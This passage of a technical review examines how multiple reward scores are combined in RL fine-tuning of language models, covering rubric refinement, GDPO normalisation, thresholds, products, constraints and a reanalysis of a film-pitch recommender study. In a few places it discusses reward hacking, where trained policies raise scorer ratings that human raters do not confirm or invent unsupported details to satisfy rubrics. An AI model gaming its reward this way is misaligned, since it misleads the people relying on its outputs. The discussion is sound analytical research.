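which is the number of independent criteria that would do as well. With $\rho = 0$, twenty criteria count as twenty. With $\rho = 0.5$, five count as 1.67 and twenty as only 1.90, and no number of them can count as more than 2.

The weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, and two of them have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is uncorrelated with both. The correlated criteria get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1, so the pair together counts 1.49 times as much as the third instead of twice as much. Even for near-perfect duplicates, the figure only falls to 1.41. The method therefore reduces double counting but leaves much of it for the overlap filter to remove.

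That filter misses some cases. In one of the study's examples, a user requests the shortest possible sales email about making online shops' websites faster, with a focus on revenue. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical jargon. The refined rubric has thirty, of which two call for a benefit tailored to the recipient's business and two others call for a mention of better search rankings.

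The refined rubric also departs from the user's request. A vague criterion about concise language replaces the word limit, and another gives credit for naming technologies such as content delivery networks. Others reward case studies, specific dollar amounts and a well-known company's results, none of which the user supplied. A policy optimised for all thirty criteria would write a long email and probably invent some of the evidence. The likely cause is the splitting rule, which is based on differences between sample responses, whether or not the user would care about them.

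### Writing criteria from several points of view

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, are more concerned with criteria that a rubric leaves out. In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the Nasdaq. An ordinary rubric rewards listing all the companies, although there are thousands, too many to fit in one answer. In their method, a model writes criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. The resulting rubric rewards admitting that the task is impractical and setting a sensible scope.

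With a 3-billion-parameter model as both author and judge, the five roles together reached 55.1% on JudgeBench. A general evaluator asked five times reached only 45.1%, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more criteria. As a training reward for a policy of the same size, the method beat the best other rubric by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on the hardest part of HealthBench.

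Fu and colleagues disagree with Shen and colleagues about overlapping criteria. They delete only exact duplicates, because they see nearly identical criteria from several roles as a sign that those criteria matter. When they had a model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones, the small judge's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 47.1%.

This doesn't quite show that duplicates are useful, because the merging step also removed conflicting criteria and shortened the list, and a shorter list produces more ties. Shen and colleagues remove overlapping criteria while adding new ones, so their rubrics still grow. A fair test would replace each duplicate with a new criterion so that the list stays the same length.

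### What a gain in reward means

When Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with refined rubrics, its reward rose by up to 160%, compared with about 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. But each policy's reward seems to come from its own kind of rubric, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

The size of a percentage gain depends heavily on the starting point. A reward with a fixed maximum can rise by 160% only if it starts below 39% of that maximum, and a policy that starts at 85% can gain at most 18%. Refinement makes a low start likely, because it splits any criterion that more than two of the eight sample responses meet. Some of the 160% therefore comes from the rubric being harder. A harder rubric helps training by leaving room for improvement, but that part of the gain doesn't measure how much better the text became.

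Benchmarks that use other people's criteria give a fairer comparison:

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9% | 55.9% |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5% | 57.0% |
| Unrefined rubric | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Refined rubric | 82.8% | 61.7% |

Refinement adds 3.6 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other. These useful gains suggest that the policy learned more than how to satisfy one particular list of criteria. But both benchmarks also grade with written criteria, so neither would penalise a fault that its criteria don't cover. In one test by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they had the rubric, and the original model's answers when they didn't.

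## Turning several scores into one reward

The usual way to combine several scores into a joint reward is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The film recommender combines its four scores this way, and rubrics combine a judge's yes/no verdicts in much the same way.

The table scores three invented pitches for *Frozen* from 0 to 1. The plain pitch sticks to the plot, much of what the gushing pitch praises isn't in the film, and the lively pitch falls between them. Precision has a weight of 1 throughout.

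| Pitch | Precision | Appeal | Reward with appeal weight 0.5 | Reward with appeal weight 2 | Reward with appeal weight 0.5 and appeal out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.2 | **1.00** | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Lively | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Gushing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | **2.0** | **4.7** |

Raising the weight on appeal from 0.5 to 2 makes the gushing pitch win instead of the plain one. In the last column, the weight is back at 0.5, but appeal is scored out of 10 instead of out of 1. This change of scale alone makes the gushing pitch win easily.

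A score's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much the score varies among the texts being compared. Adding a constant to every appeal score changes nothing, but doubling every appeal score has the same effect as doubling the weight on appeal. The film recommender's weight on precision is twenty times its weight on appeal, but that alone doesn't make precision twenty times as important. The balance can also shift while the weights stay fixed, if one score's spread grows or shrinks during training, or if somebody adds another signal, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

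### What a weighted sum can reach

A text is on the Pareto front if no available alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All three pitches are on the front. A fourth pitch with a precision of 0.5 and an appeal of 0.3 would not be, because the lively pitch scores higher on both.

Being on the front is only weak evidence that a model is good. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes to write programs that are both correct and fast. One model on their front has half a billion parameters, and its programs ran faster than the reference solution 68% of the time, more often than any other model's. But that comparison covers only programs that passed every test, and the model solved only 4% of the 228 test problems.

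The lively pitch never wins in the table, and no other weight on appeal would change that. It beats the plain pitch only if the weight is above 1.5, and the gushing pitch only if the weight is below 0.8. On a graph of precision against appeal, the lively pitch lies below the straight line that joins the other two. Whatever the weight, a point below that line has a lower weighted sum than at least one of the line's ends, so maximising the sum never selects it.

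But a policy can vary which pitch it writes, and training maximises its average reward. A policy that writes the plain pitch four times in seven and the gushing pitch three times in seven has an average precision of 0.6 and an average appeal of 0.5. On average, it is as precise as always writing the lively pitch, and more appealing. Changing the proportions can give any point on the line between the plain and gushing pitches, which fills in the dent.

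The argument works for any policies A and B and any number of criteria. Let $u$ and $v$ be their lists of average scores, and let policy C give each text $q$ times its probability under A plus $1-q$ times its probability under B. The averages for C are then $qu+(1-q)v$. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the average scores, with non-negative weights that are not all zero.

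This guarantee assumes that the policy can give texts any probabilities, but a real network may be unable to represent a particular mixture. It also assumes that each text has fixed scores and that only their averages matter. Even the right weights may not single out the desired policy. In the *Frozen* example, the necessary appeal weight of 1 gives the plain and gushing pitches the same reward, 1.1, so every mixture of them ties. A KL penalty breaks the tie. If the starting model writes all three pitches equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes the plain and gushing pitches 42% of the time each and the lively one 16% of the time.

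However, each viewer gets only one pitch. Under the four-in-seven policy, three viewers in seven get one with a precision of 0.2, and the rest get a dull one. A designer who wants every viewer to get something fairly accurate and fairly interesting would choose the lively pitch each time, despite its lower average appeal. A weighted sum can't express that preference, because it values a point of precision equally wherever it occurs. The reward would have to combine each text's scores by some rule other than addition.

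### Normalising each score first

When there are several criteria, GRPO users commonly add up each response's scores and then standardise the totals within each group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) shows how this discards information.

Take two responses, A and B, and two criteria that each pay 0 or 1. If A meets neither criterion and B meets one, their totals are 0 and 1, and their advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If B meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap has doubled, but so has the standard deviation, so the advantages are still −0.707 and 0.707. B gets no extra credit for meeting the other criterion. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. The version in the earlier GRPO examples would give ±1.)

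GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, standardises each criterion separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the score of response $j$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. When B meets both criteria, it gets 0.707 from each, for a total of 1.414. When it meets only one, the responses tie on the other criterion, which adds nothing, so the total is 0.707. The last step standardises the results across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the advantages from growing with the number of criteria.

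This also removes the problem of units. Scoring appeal out of 10 instead of 1 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of its fraction by ten, so the advantages stay the same.

GDPO can also give different advantages to responses with equal totals, as *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves. With equal weights, the plain and gushing pitches both total 1.1 and the lively one totals 1.0. GRPO gives the plain and gushing pitches an advantage of 0.71 each and the lively one −1.41. GDPO, before its last step, gives 0.14 to the plain pitch, 0.08 to the gushing one and −0.22 to the lively one. GRPO's advantages are much larger in magnitude because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is tiny when gains in appeal nearly cancel losses in precision.

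One example in Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't work. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. According to the paper, GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But the two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel.

The experiments covered three tasks. One was tool calling, in which a model has to call the right software function in the right format. Another was mathematics, in which models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table includes results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

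| Policy and measure | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calls in the correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
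| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five runs. On AIME, both methods produced shorter answers but were less accurate than the untrained model, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. GDPO kept more answers within the length limit in all 15 mathematics comparisons (three models on five benchmarks) but was more accurate in only ten. In programming, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. When the researchers added a reward for programs that run without errors, the pass rates were about equal, and GDPO's programs had fewer errors and broke the length limit less often.

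A simpler remedy would keep the sum and drop the division by the standard deviation. In the tool-calling test, policies trained that way were nearly as accurate as those trained with ordinary GRPO but never produced the correct format.

Two other studies used criteria closer to precision and appeal. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two scores, one from a checklist of whether the picture matched the request and one for how much people would like it. Training on either score alone lowered the other, whereas GDPO raised both. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn a list of musical notes into a program that plays them. One score measured how exactly the program reproduced the notes, and a judge graded the code's readability on a twelve-item rubric. With no weight on readability, the model came close to copying the music note by note. Raising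 that weight made the code more readable but less faithful to the music. GDPO doesn't remove the trade-off, so someone still has to choose the weights.

### Whether normalising magnifies noise

Results from other groups are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' programming tests, GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at three of the four model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest, 7 billion parameters.

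Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report a much worse outcome. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give short, correct mathematical answers. Its average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after GRPO on the sum and 13.4% after GDPO. Nearly all of the GDPO policy's answers were within the length limit, so it had apparently learned to give short answers at the expense of correct ones. A version without GDPO's batch-wide step reached 38.8%, which suggests that this step, rather than separate normalisation, may be to blame. Liu and colleagues had added the step because training sometimes failed without it. In the same group's tool-calling tests, GDPO was about 1.7 points more accurate than GRPO on the sum.

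There is a more basic objection, which concerns noise. Jiang and colleagues work out how far a response's advantage moves when its score on criterion $k$ changes slightly:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial r_{k,j}} = \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}-\frac{A_{k,j}^2}{G}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores on that criterion and $A_{k,j}$ is the response's standardised score on it. The smaller the spread, the larger the effect of any error. With a weight of 1 and 16 responses, a scoring error of 0.005 on an average response moves its advantage by less than 0.02 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but by about 0.5 if it is 0.01.

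Precision could easily get into this state once a policy writes mostly accurate pitches. All 16 pitches in a group may then score between 0.97 and 0.99, and the remaining differences may be mostly classifier noise. GDPO gives those differences as much influence as it gave real errors at the start of training. If the scores were added before normalisation, larger differences in appeal would outweigh them.

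The problem also exists with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of a standardised update, and this bound doubles whenever the variance of the rewards halves. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) concludes from failed training runs that the danger of an extra score depends less on its size than on how much it still varies within a group once the policy has nearly maximised it.

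Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested the effect of noise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness and length, and corrupted the length reward by setting it to zero for a fraction of responses. Without this corruption, training raised correctness by 10 to 12 points. Corrupting 10% of the length rewards did almost no harm, but corrupting 30% lowered correctness under GDPO by 5.9 points, so noise in a minor criterion cancelled about half of the improvement in the main one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the test didn't include GRPO on the summed scores, so it doesn't show whether adding the scores first would have been safer.

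Several proposed repairs change the formula again. DVAO, the method from Jiang and colleagues, multiplies each criterion's weight by its standard deviation, so that criteria with little spread count for less. This cancels the division in GDPO's formula:

$$\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_{k,j} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})\big)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary weighted sum with its average subtracted. DVAO then divides by a number that is the same for the whole group, so it ranks the responses exactly as the weighted sum does, and the choice of units matters again. It protects against noise with a small spread but not noise with a large one, because random zeros increase a criterion's spread and therefore its weight. In the corruption test it lost 10.2 points, nearly all of its gain. CorrGRPO also keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor, which it bases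 on the correlations between scores. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points on Hu and colleagues' programming benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues instead reduce a criterion's weight as the policy gets better at it. If $s_k$ is the average score as a fraction of the available range, the weight becomes $w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma$. This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, although in ten of them more answers exceeded the length limit. The rule looks risky for film pitches because it shifts weight from precision to appeal just when the pitches have become accurate. With $\gamma = 1$, an average precision of 0.95 and an average appeal of 0.40, it multiplies the weight of precision by 0.05 and that of appeal by 0.60, so the weight of appeal relative to precision increases twelvefold. The weight of precision recovers only after the policy has started making errors again.

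Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, use ranks instead of standardised scores. They object that, with standardising, one unusually high score gives a negative advantage to all responses tied below it. If four responses score 0, 0, 0 and 1, standardising gives −0.58 to each of the tied responses and 1.73 to the other. The paper's rank formula gives −0.33 and 1, so the penalty is smaller but the proportion is the same. Ranks limit the effect of extreme scores when the others differ, but they also treat a gap of 0.001 like a gap of 0.5, which does not help against noise.

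### When one criterion is much easier than another

Liu and colleagues found that adjusting the weights often fails when one criterion is much easier to satisfy. In their mathematics runs with the smallest model, the policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. With the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 moved the share of AIME answers over the length limit by no more than 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. They say that a model often optimises for the easy reward regardless of its weight. The result at 0.25 makes that claim a little too strong, but a designer could still halve a weight and see almost no effect.

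Ties are part of the reason. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they tie on correctness, so correctness adds zero to every advantage whatever its weight, and the update depends entirely on length.

The paper's remedy is to give the length reward only when the answer is correct. With this condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of its answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO improved less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect under this condition.

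Film pitches don't quite fit this pattern. Precision most needs protection, but it may also be the easiest criterion to meet, since a pitch can simply copy the description. Rewarding appeal only when a pitch is precise would discourage made-up details but not copying.

### Thresholds, products and constraints

The three *Frozen* pitches illustrate how other rules would work. Here $p$ is precision, $a$ is appeal, and appeal has a weight of 2, the weight at which the gushing pitch won the weighted sum.

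A threshold pays for appeal only if precision reaches a set level $t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} p + 2a & \text{if } p \ge t \\ p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $t = 0.5$, the gushing pitch's reward falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and the lively pitch scores highest, with 1.4 to the plain pitch's 1.3. Above the threshold, appeal can still make up for errors at the same rate as before, so the lively pitch beats the more accurate plain one. Raising $t$ to 0.8 would make the plain pitch win.

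The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. A pitch with an appeal of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.49 if its precision is 0.49, and 2.31 if its precision is 0.51. The policy therefore gains a lot by getting a pitch just past the threshold, even if the pitch gets there only because the classifier slightly overrates it. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) nevertheless recommends rewarding side criteria only when the answer is correct, after trying four variants of GDPO that all failed.

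A product multiplies the scores:

$$r = p \times a$$

The plain and gushing pitches both earn 0.18 and the lively one earns 0.24, so the lively pitch now wins, although no weighted sum could choose it. Multiplying the scores gives higher rewards to texts that do reasonably well on everything. Appeal can still make up for errors, but only in proportion, so doubling the appeal offsets halving the precision. Errors rule a pitch out only when its precision is exactly zero.

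*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to adapt to its users by multiplying two scores. A judge gives a response 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is this number times a personalisation score. The user provides the personalisation score when they give feedback, and otherwise the model predicts it. An incomplete response gets no reward however well it suits the user, which is meant to stop the policy from sacrificing the task for a personal style. With simulated users who gave feedback a quarter of the time, the assistant's score rose from 2.36 to 4.58 out of 10, compared with 4.45 for the best rival method that didn't also retrieve past conversations. All the methods were graded on the same product, so the comparison tests COPE as a whole and not the choice of a product over a sum.

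Multiplication also requires scores that can't be negative, but the film recommender's appeal score can be. If a pitch has an appeal of −1, its reward is −0.9 with a precision of 0.9 and −0.2 with a precision of 0.2, so the policy would get a higher reward by being less accurate.

A constraint sets a minimum for one score and maximises the other:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[p] \ge c$$

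The usual way to solve this is to train on the reward $a + \lambda p$ and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c-\bar p)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average precision in that round and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier is the weight on precision, but the designer chooses a target and lets training find the weight. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained problem of this kind, as Song and colleagues note.

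Suppose $c$ is 0.6, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The policy writes only the gushing pitch, whose precision is 0.4 below the target, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 each round. After five rounds it reaches 1, where the plain and gushing pitches tie. If the policy then switches entirely to the plain pitch, its precision of 0.9 is above the target and $\lambda$ falls again. The best solution is the earlier mixture, which uses the plain pitch four times in seven and the gushing one otherwise. This mixture meets the constraint on average, but 43% of viewers still get a pitch with a precision of 0.2.

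A better constraint for this purpose would limit the share of bad pitches. If at most 1% of pitches may have a precision below 0.5, the best policy writes the lively pitch 99% of the time and the gushing one 1% of the time.

| Rule | Plain | Lively | Gushing | Can appeal pay for a factual error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $p+2a$ | 1.3 | 1.4 | **2.0** | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| GDPO with the same weights | −0.88 | −0.56 | **1.44** | Yes, at a rate that depends on the spread in each group |
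| Threshold at 0.5 | 1.3 | **1.4** | 0.2 | Only above the threshold |
| Product | 0.18 | **0.24** | 0.18 | Yes, in proportion, unless precision is zero |
| Constraint, average precision of at least 0.6 | 57% of pitches | 0% | 43% of pitches | Yes in a single pitch, if others make up the average |

The strictest option is a veto, which gives a bad text a fixed penalty whatever its other scores. Song and colleagues used one for a model that practises caring for simulated dementia patients. A judge flags dangerous conduct, such as approving something unsafe, and every flagged conversation gets an advantage of $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is fixed rather than learned. $\lambda$ must be greater than 5 to keep this advantage below that of any safe conversation, because the model's five ranked scores can each fall to −1. Adding the veto to GDPO reduced the share of conversations with violations from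 7.6% to 2.8%, but also lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. When ranks and rewards for each turn were added as well, violations fell to 2.1% and quality rose to 0.82.

Most of the evidence that the rule matters comes from tasks with a checkable answer or an obvious danger. Williams's experiment with broader principles, such as empathy, showed no clear effect.

Stricter rules also make the precision scorer's mistakes more harmful. If the scorer penalises a true but unsupported sentence, such as the one naming the director of *Terminator 2*, a weighted sum lowers the pitch's reward by at most the full weight of precision, while a product or a veto could remove the whole reward.

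## What the 2023 film-recommendation experiment found

The joint reward for precision, appeal and personalisation originated with the film recommender, whose results are best read as those of a first attempt. The experiment was small, its models have long been surpassed, and most of its measurements come from the same four scorers that supplied the training reward. It is still worth examining in detail because the researchers also trained a policy on each score alone and had people rate the pitches, and those ratings differed from the scorers' results in some important places.

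### The models and the weights

Jeong and colleagues trained two policies on the joint reward, P4LM and a smaller version called P4LM-S, and compared them with three baselines:

- PaLM2-L, the large model that had written the study's data, received the film description and the user's profile as text. Its prompt had eight instructions, among them to excite the user, to be factual and to write a long pitch.
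- The text baseline was PaLM2-XS, a much smaller model, trained to imitate the sample pitches. It also received the description and the profile as text.
- The vector baseline was the same small model, trained on the same pitches, but it received the user as a vector, as P4LM does.

The vector baseline matters most, because reinforcement learning started from it. Comparing it with P4LM is the nearest thing in the study to a before-and-after test. (The paper names the same base model for P4LM and P4LM-S, which is presumably a slip, since it describes one as smaller than the other.)

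The joint reward weighted precision at 2.0, appeal at 0.1, personalisation at 1.0 and preference relevance at 1.0. The researchers found these weights by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. Comparing combinations requires a measure other than the joint reward, because the joint reward changes with the weights. For example, doubling all four weights would double a positive total even if the pitches stayed the same. The paper doesn't identify the measure used, so it is hard to know what these weights are optimal for.

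### How the joint model scored

Each model wrote pitches for 200 user-film pairs kept out of training, and the four scorers graded the pitches. The ± figures are probably standard errors, although the paper doesn't define them.

| Model | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal | Preference relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-L | 0.57 ± 0.02 | −8.70 ± 0.60 | −1.84 ± 0.55 | 93.22 ± 0.47 |
| Text baseline | 0.53 ± 0.02 | −7.45 ± 0.54 | −0.82 ± 0.54 | 93.09 ± 0.48 |
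| Vector baseline | 0.54 ± 0.02 | −12.28 ± 0.50 | −0.83 ± 0.51 | 93.14 ± 0.55 |
| P4LM | 0.71 ± 0.02 | −5.94 ± 0.56 | 3.45 ± 0.58 | 90.94 ± 0.46 |
| P4LM-S | 0.65 ± 0.02 | −5.72 ± 0.56 | 4.74 ± 0.54 | 90.04 ± 0.49 |

P4LM scored higher than the vector baseline on precision, personalisation and appeal, but lower on preference relevance. All four differences are at least three times their combined standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. P4LM also beat PaLM2-L on the same three scores, despite being far smaller and not receiving the user's profile as text. That comparison slightly favours P4LM, which was trained using these scorers, while PaLM2-L was only prompted.

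Jeong and colleagues accept the loss of preference relevance as the price of the other gains, because they consider personalisation and precision more important.

The researchers also report that P4LM's appeal is about 300% higher than PaLM2-L's, but this figure means very little because the zero point of the appeal score is arbitrary. The averages in the table are −1.84 for PaLM2-L and 3.45 for P4LM, and dividing the gain of 5.29 points by 1.84 gives a similar figure, 288%. If the researchers had added 10 to every appeal score, the same gain would run from 8.16 to 13.45, an increase of 65%.

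On preference relevance, the vector baseline scored as high as the two models given the user's profile. Jeong and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and took it as a sign that the baseline had learned to interpret the user's vector. The personalisation scorer doesn't support this interpretation very well, because it scored the vector baseline almost five points below the text baseline.

Another possible explanation is that preference relevance hardly depends on the user. The scorer first selects the profile statements closest to the film's description, and nearly any pitch for that film will resemble those statements. Scoring the same pitches against another user's profile would have tested this. If the scores had stayed around 93, the measure would have been useless for judging whether a pitch suited a particular user.

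### Which score drove the total

Precision has the largest weight, but the personalisation score moves over a much wider range. Multiplying each of P4LM's gains over the vector baseline by its weight gives the contributions to the joint reward:

| Score | Weight | Change from vector baseline | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2.0 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Appeal | 0.1 | +4.28 | +0.43 |
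| Personalisation | 1.0 | +6.34 | +6.34 |
| Preference relevance | 1.0 | −2.20 | −2.20 or −0.02 |

On these figures, personalisation accounted for 89% of the weighted gains. Precision contributed less than appeal, although its weight was twenty times as large. It would have needed a weight of about 37 to match personalisation's contribution. Replacing a completely unsupported pitch with a completely supported one adds at most 2 points of reward, less than a third of the average improvement in personalisation.

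The last row has two values because the scale of preference relevance is unclear. The paper defines the score as an average of cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1, but the table has values above 90. The researchers probably multiplied the scores by 100 for printing. If training used the original scale, the fall in preference relevance lowered P4LM's reward by 0.02 points, and the net gain was 7.09. If training used the printed scale, the fall lowered the reward by 2.20 points, more than six times what precision added, and the net gain was 4.91.

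A bigger uncertainty is whether training used the reported scales for the other scores. If it did, the joint policy was in effect a personalisation policy with small corrections, and it should have ended up close to the study's policy trained on personalisation alone.

### Training on one score at a time

The researchers trained four more policies, each on a single score. The last column below applies the joint reward's weights to the reported averages, with preference relevance divided by 100.

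| Trained on | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal | Preference relevance | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (vector baseline) | 0.54 | −12.28 | −0.83 | 93.14 | −10.35 |
| All four (P4LM) | 0.71 | −5.94 | 3.45 | 90.94 | −3.27 |
| Precision | 0.76 | −11.23 | −0.64 | 92.02 | −8.85 |
| Personalisation | 0.47 | −0.77 | 8.62 | 90.20 | 1.93 |
| Appeal | 0.52 | −6.40 | 6.05 | 90.21 | −3.85 |
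| Preference relevance | 0.50 | −10.61 | 0.72 | 92.46 | −8.61 |

The policy trained on personalisation alone has a weighted total 5.2 points higher than P4LM, which was meant to maximise that total. With preference relevance on the printed scale, the lead is still 4.5 points. The two policies also behaved differently. P4LM's precision rose by 0.17, about three-quarters of the gain from training on precision alone, whereas the personalisation policy's precision fell by 0.07. P4LM was hardly more personalised than the appeal policy, which never received a personalisation score.

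The KL penalty could have held P4LM back, but with the same $\beta$ it would have held back the personalisation policy about as much. The runs may have had different values of $\beta$ or different lengths, neither of which the paper reports. Or the researchers may have rescaled the scores before adding them. If they divided each score by its spread, which the ± figures roughly indicate, precision would account for the largest part of P4LM's gain, and P4LM would have the highest weighted total of all nine models, narrowly ahead of the precision policy. Weights of 2.0 for precision and 0.1 for appeal would also make more sense. However, the only adjustment the paper describes is subtracting the average from the appeal score.

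Personalisation dominated the reward as the paper describes it, but the policy behaved as if precision had counted for much more. Anyone copying the published weights would need to know which scales they apply to, and the paper doesn't make that clear.

The personalisation policy also got the highest appeal score of any model, 8.62, well above the 6.05 of the policy trained on appeal. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a pitch tailored to its reader may be inherently appealing. That is possible, but the overlap between the two scorers may be enough to explain the score. The result also means that the appeal policy fell well short of the highest score it could have got from its own scorer, either because its training stopped too early or because it stayed closer to its starting point.

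Training on preference relevance, by contrast, didn't raise preference relevance. The policy scored 92.46, compared with 93.14 before training, a difference within the margin of error. This was the highest score among the four single-reward policies, but only because the other three fell further. The score may already have been too high before training to rise much.

The same comparison weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that training on precision unexpectedly boosts preference relevance. Jeong and colleagues propose that more factual pitches also match the reader's preferences better. The precision policy scores 92.02 on preference relevance, above the personalisation and appeal policies but slightly below the vector baseline, so precision training seems to have lowered the score less than the other two did.

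The researchers also varied the weights in the joint reward and recorded how often the resulting policies outscored PaLM2-L. More weight on appeal raised personalisation, which fits the overlap between those scorers. More weight on precision raised preference relevance, but more weight on preference relevance lowered precision. A pitch that stays close to the film description also stays close to the profile statements, because those were chosen for their similarity to the description. But a pitch can echo the profile and still make claims that the description doesn't support.

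### How people rated the same policies

All the results so far depend on the scorers. To check the scorers, the researchers hired 100 raters and sampled 200 pairs of film descriptions and user profiles for each model they tested. Raters saw the description, the profile and a pitch, then rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5. The precision statement was "all the information presented in the pitch is grounded in the original movie plot". None of the three statements was specifically about preference relevance.

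| Trained on | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4.18 ± 0.05 | 3.92 ± 0.05 | 4.36 ± 0.06 |
| Personalisation | 4.33 ± 0.05 | 3.96 ± 0.06 | 4.05 ± 0.06 |
| Appeal | 4.53 ± 0.05 | 3.94 ± 0.06 | 4.43 ± 0.05 |
| Preference relevance | 4.44 ± 0.06 | 3.93 ± 0.07 | 4.39 ± 0.06 |

Human raters gave the precision policy the lowest rating for precision and the appeal policy the highest, a gap of 0.35, or about five times its standard error. The personalisation policy got the lowest human rating for appeal, although it had by far the highest score from the appeal scorer. Jeong and colleagues see this as possible reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

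The rankings fit that suspicion rather well. Without the precision policy, the machine scores and the raters' scores put the other three policies in the same order for precision (appeal, preference relevance, personalisation). Without the personalisation policy, the two sets of scores also give the same order for appeal. In each case the disagreement comes from the one policy with the highest machine score. Some of the gaps between the remaining policies are small enough for the agreement to be luck, but one would expect this pattern from scorers that are roughly right about ordinary pitches and badly wrong about the pitches they score highest.

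The precision result may have a less troubling explanation. A pitch that calls a film "visually stunning" with "a great story" contains almost nothing to check, so a rater may agree that all of it is grounded in the plot, while the entailment classifier would probably give it a low score. A pitch full of plot details gives a rater many more chances to find a fault. If so, the raters and the classifier were partly measuring different things. The paper includes no pitches from the single-reward policies, so it is difficult to choose between the two explanations. It seems unlikely that raters generally disliked the precision policy's writing, since they gave it 4.36 for appeal, close to the highest score.

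The raters gave the four policies almost the same personalisation ratings. The scorer's averages had ranged from −11.23 to −0.77. The raters put the policies in the same order, but their ratings differed by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, less than the error on any one rating. The scorer may have been picking up differences in style that have little to do with fit, or the raters may have been unable to judge fit on behalf of a stranger. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* later gave some support to the first explanation. In that study, people judged personalised responses no better than generic ones, although language-model judges widely rated them as better.

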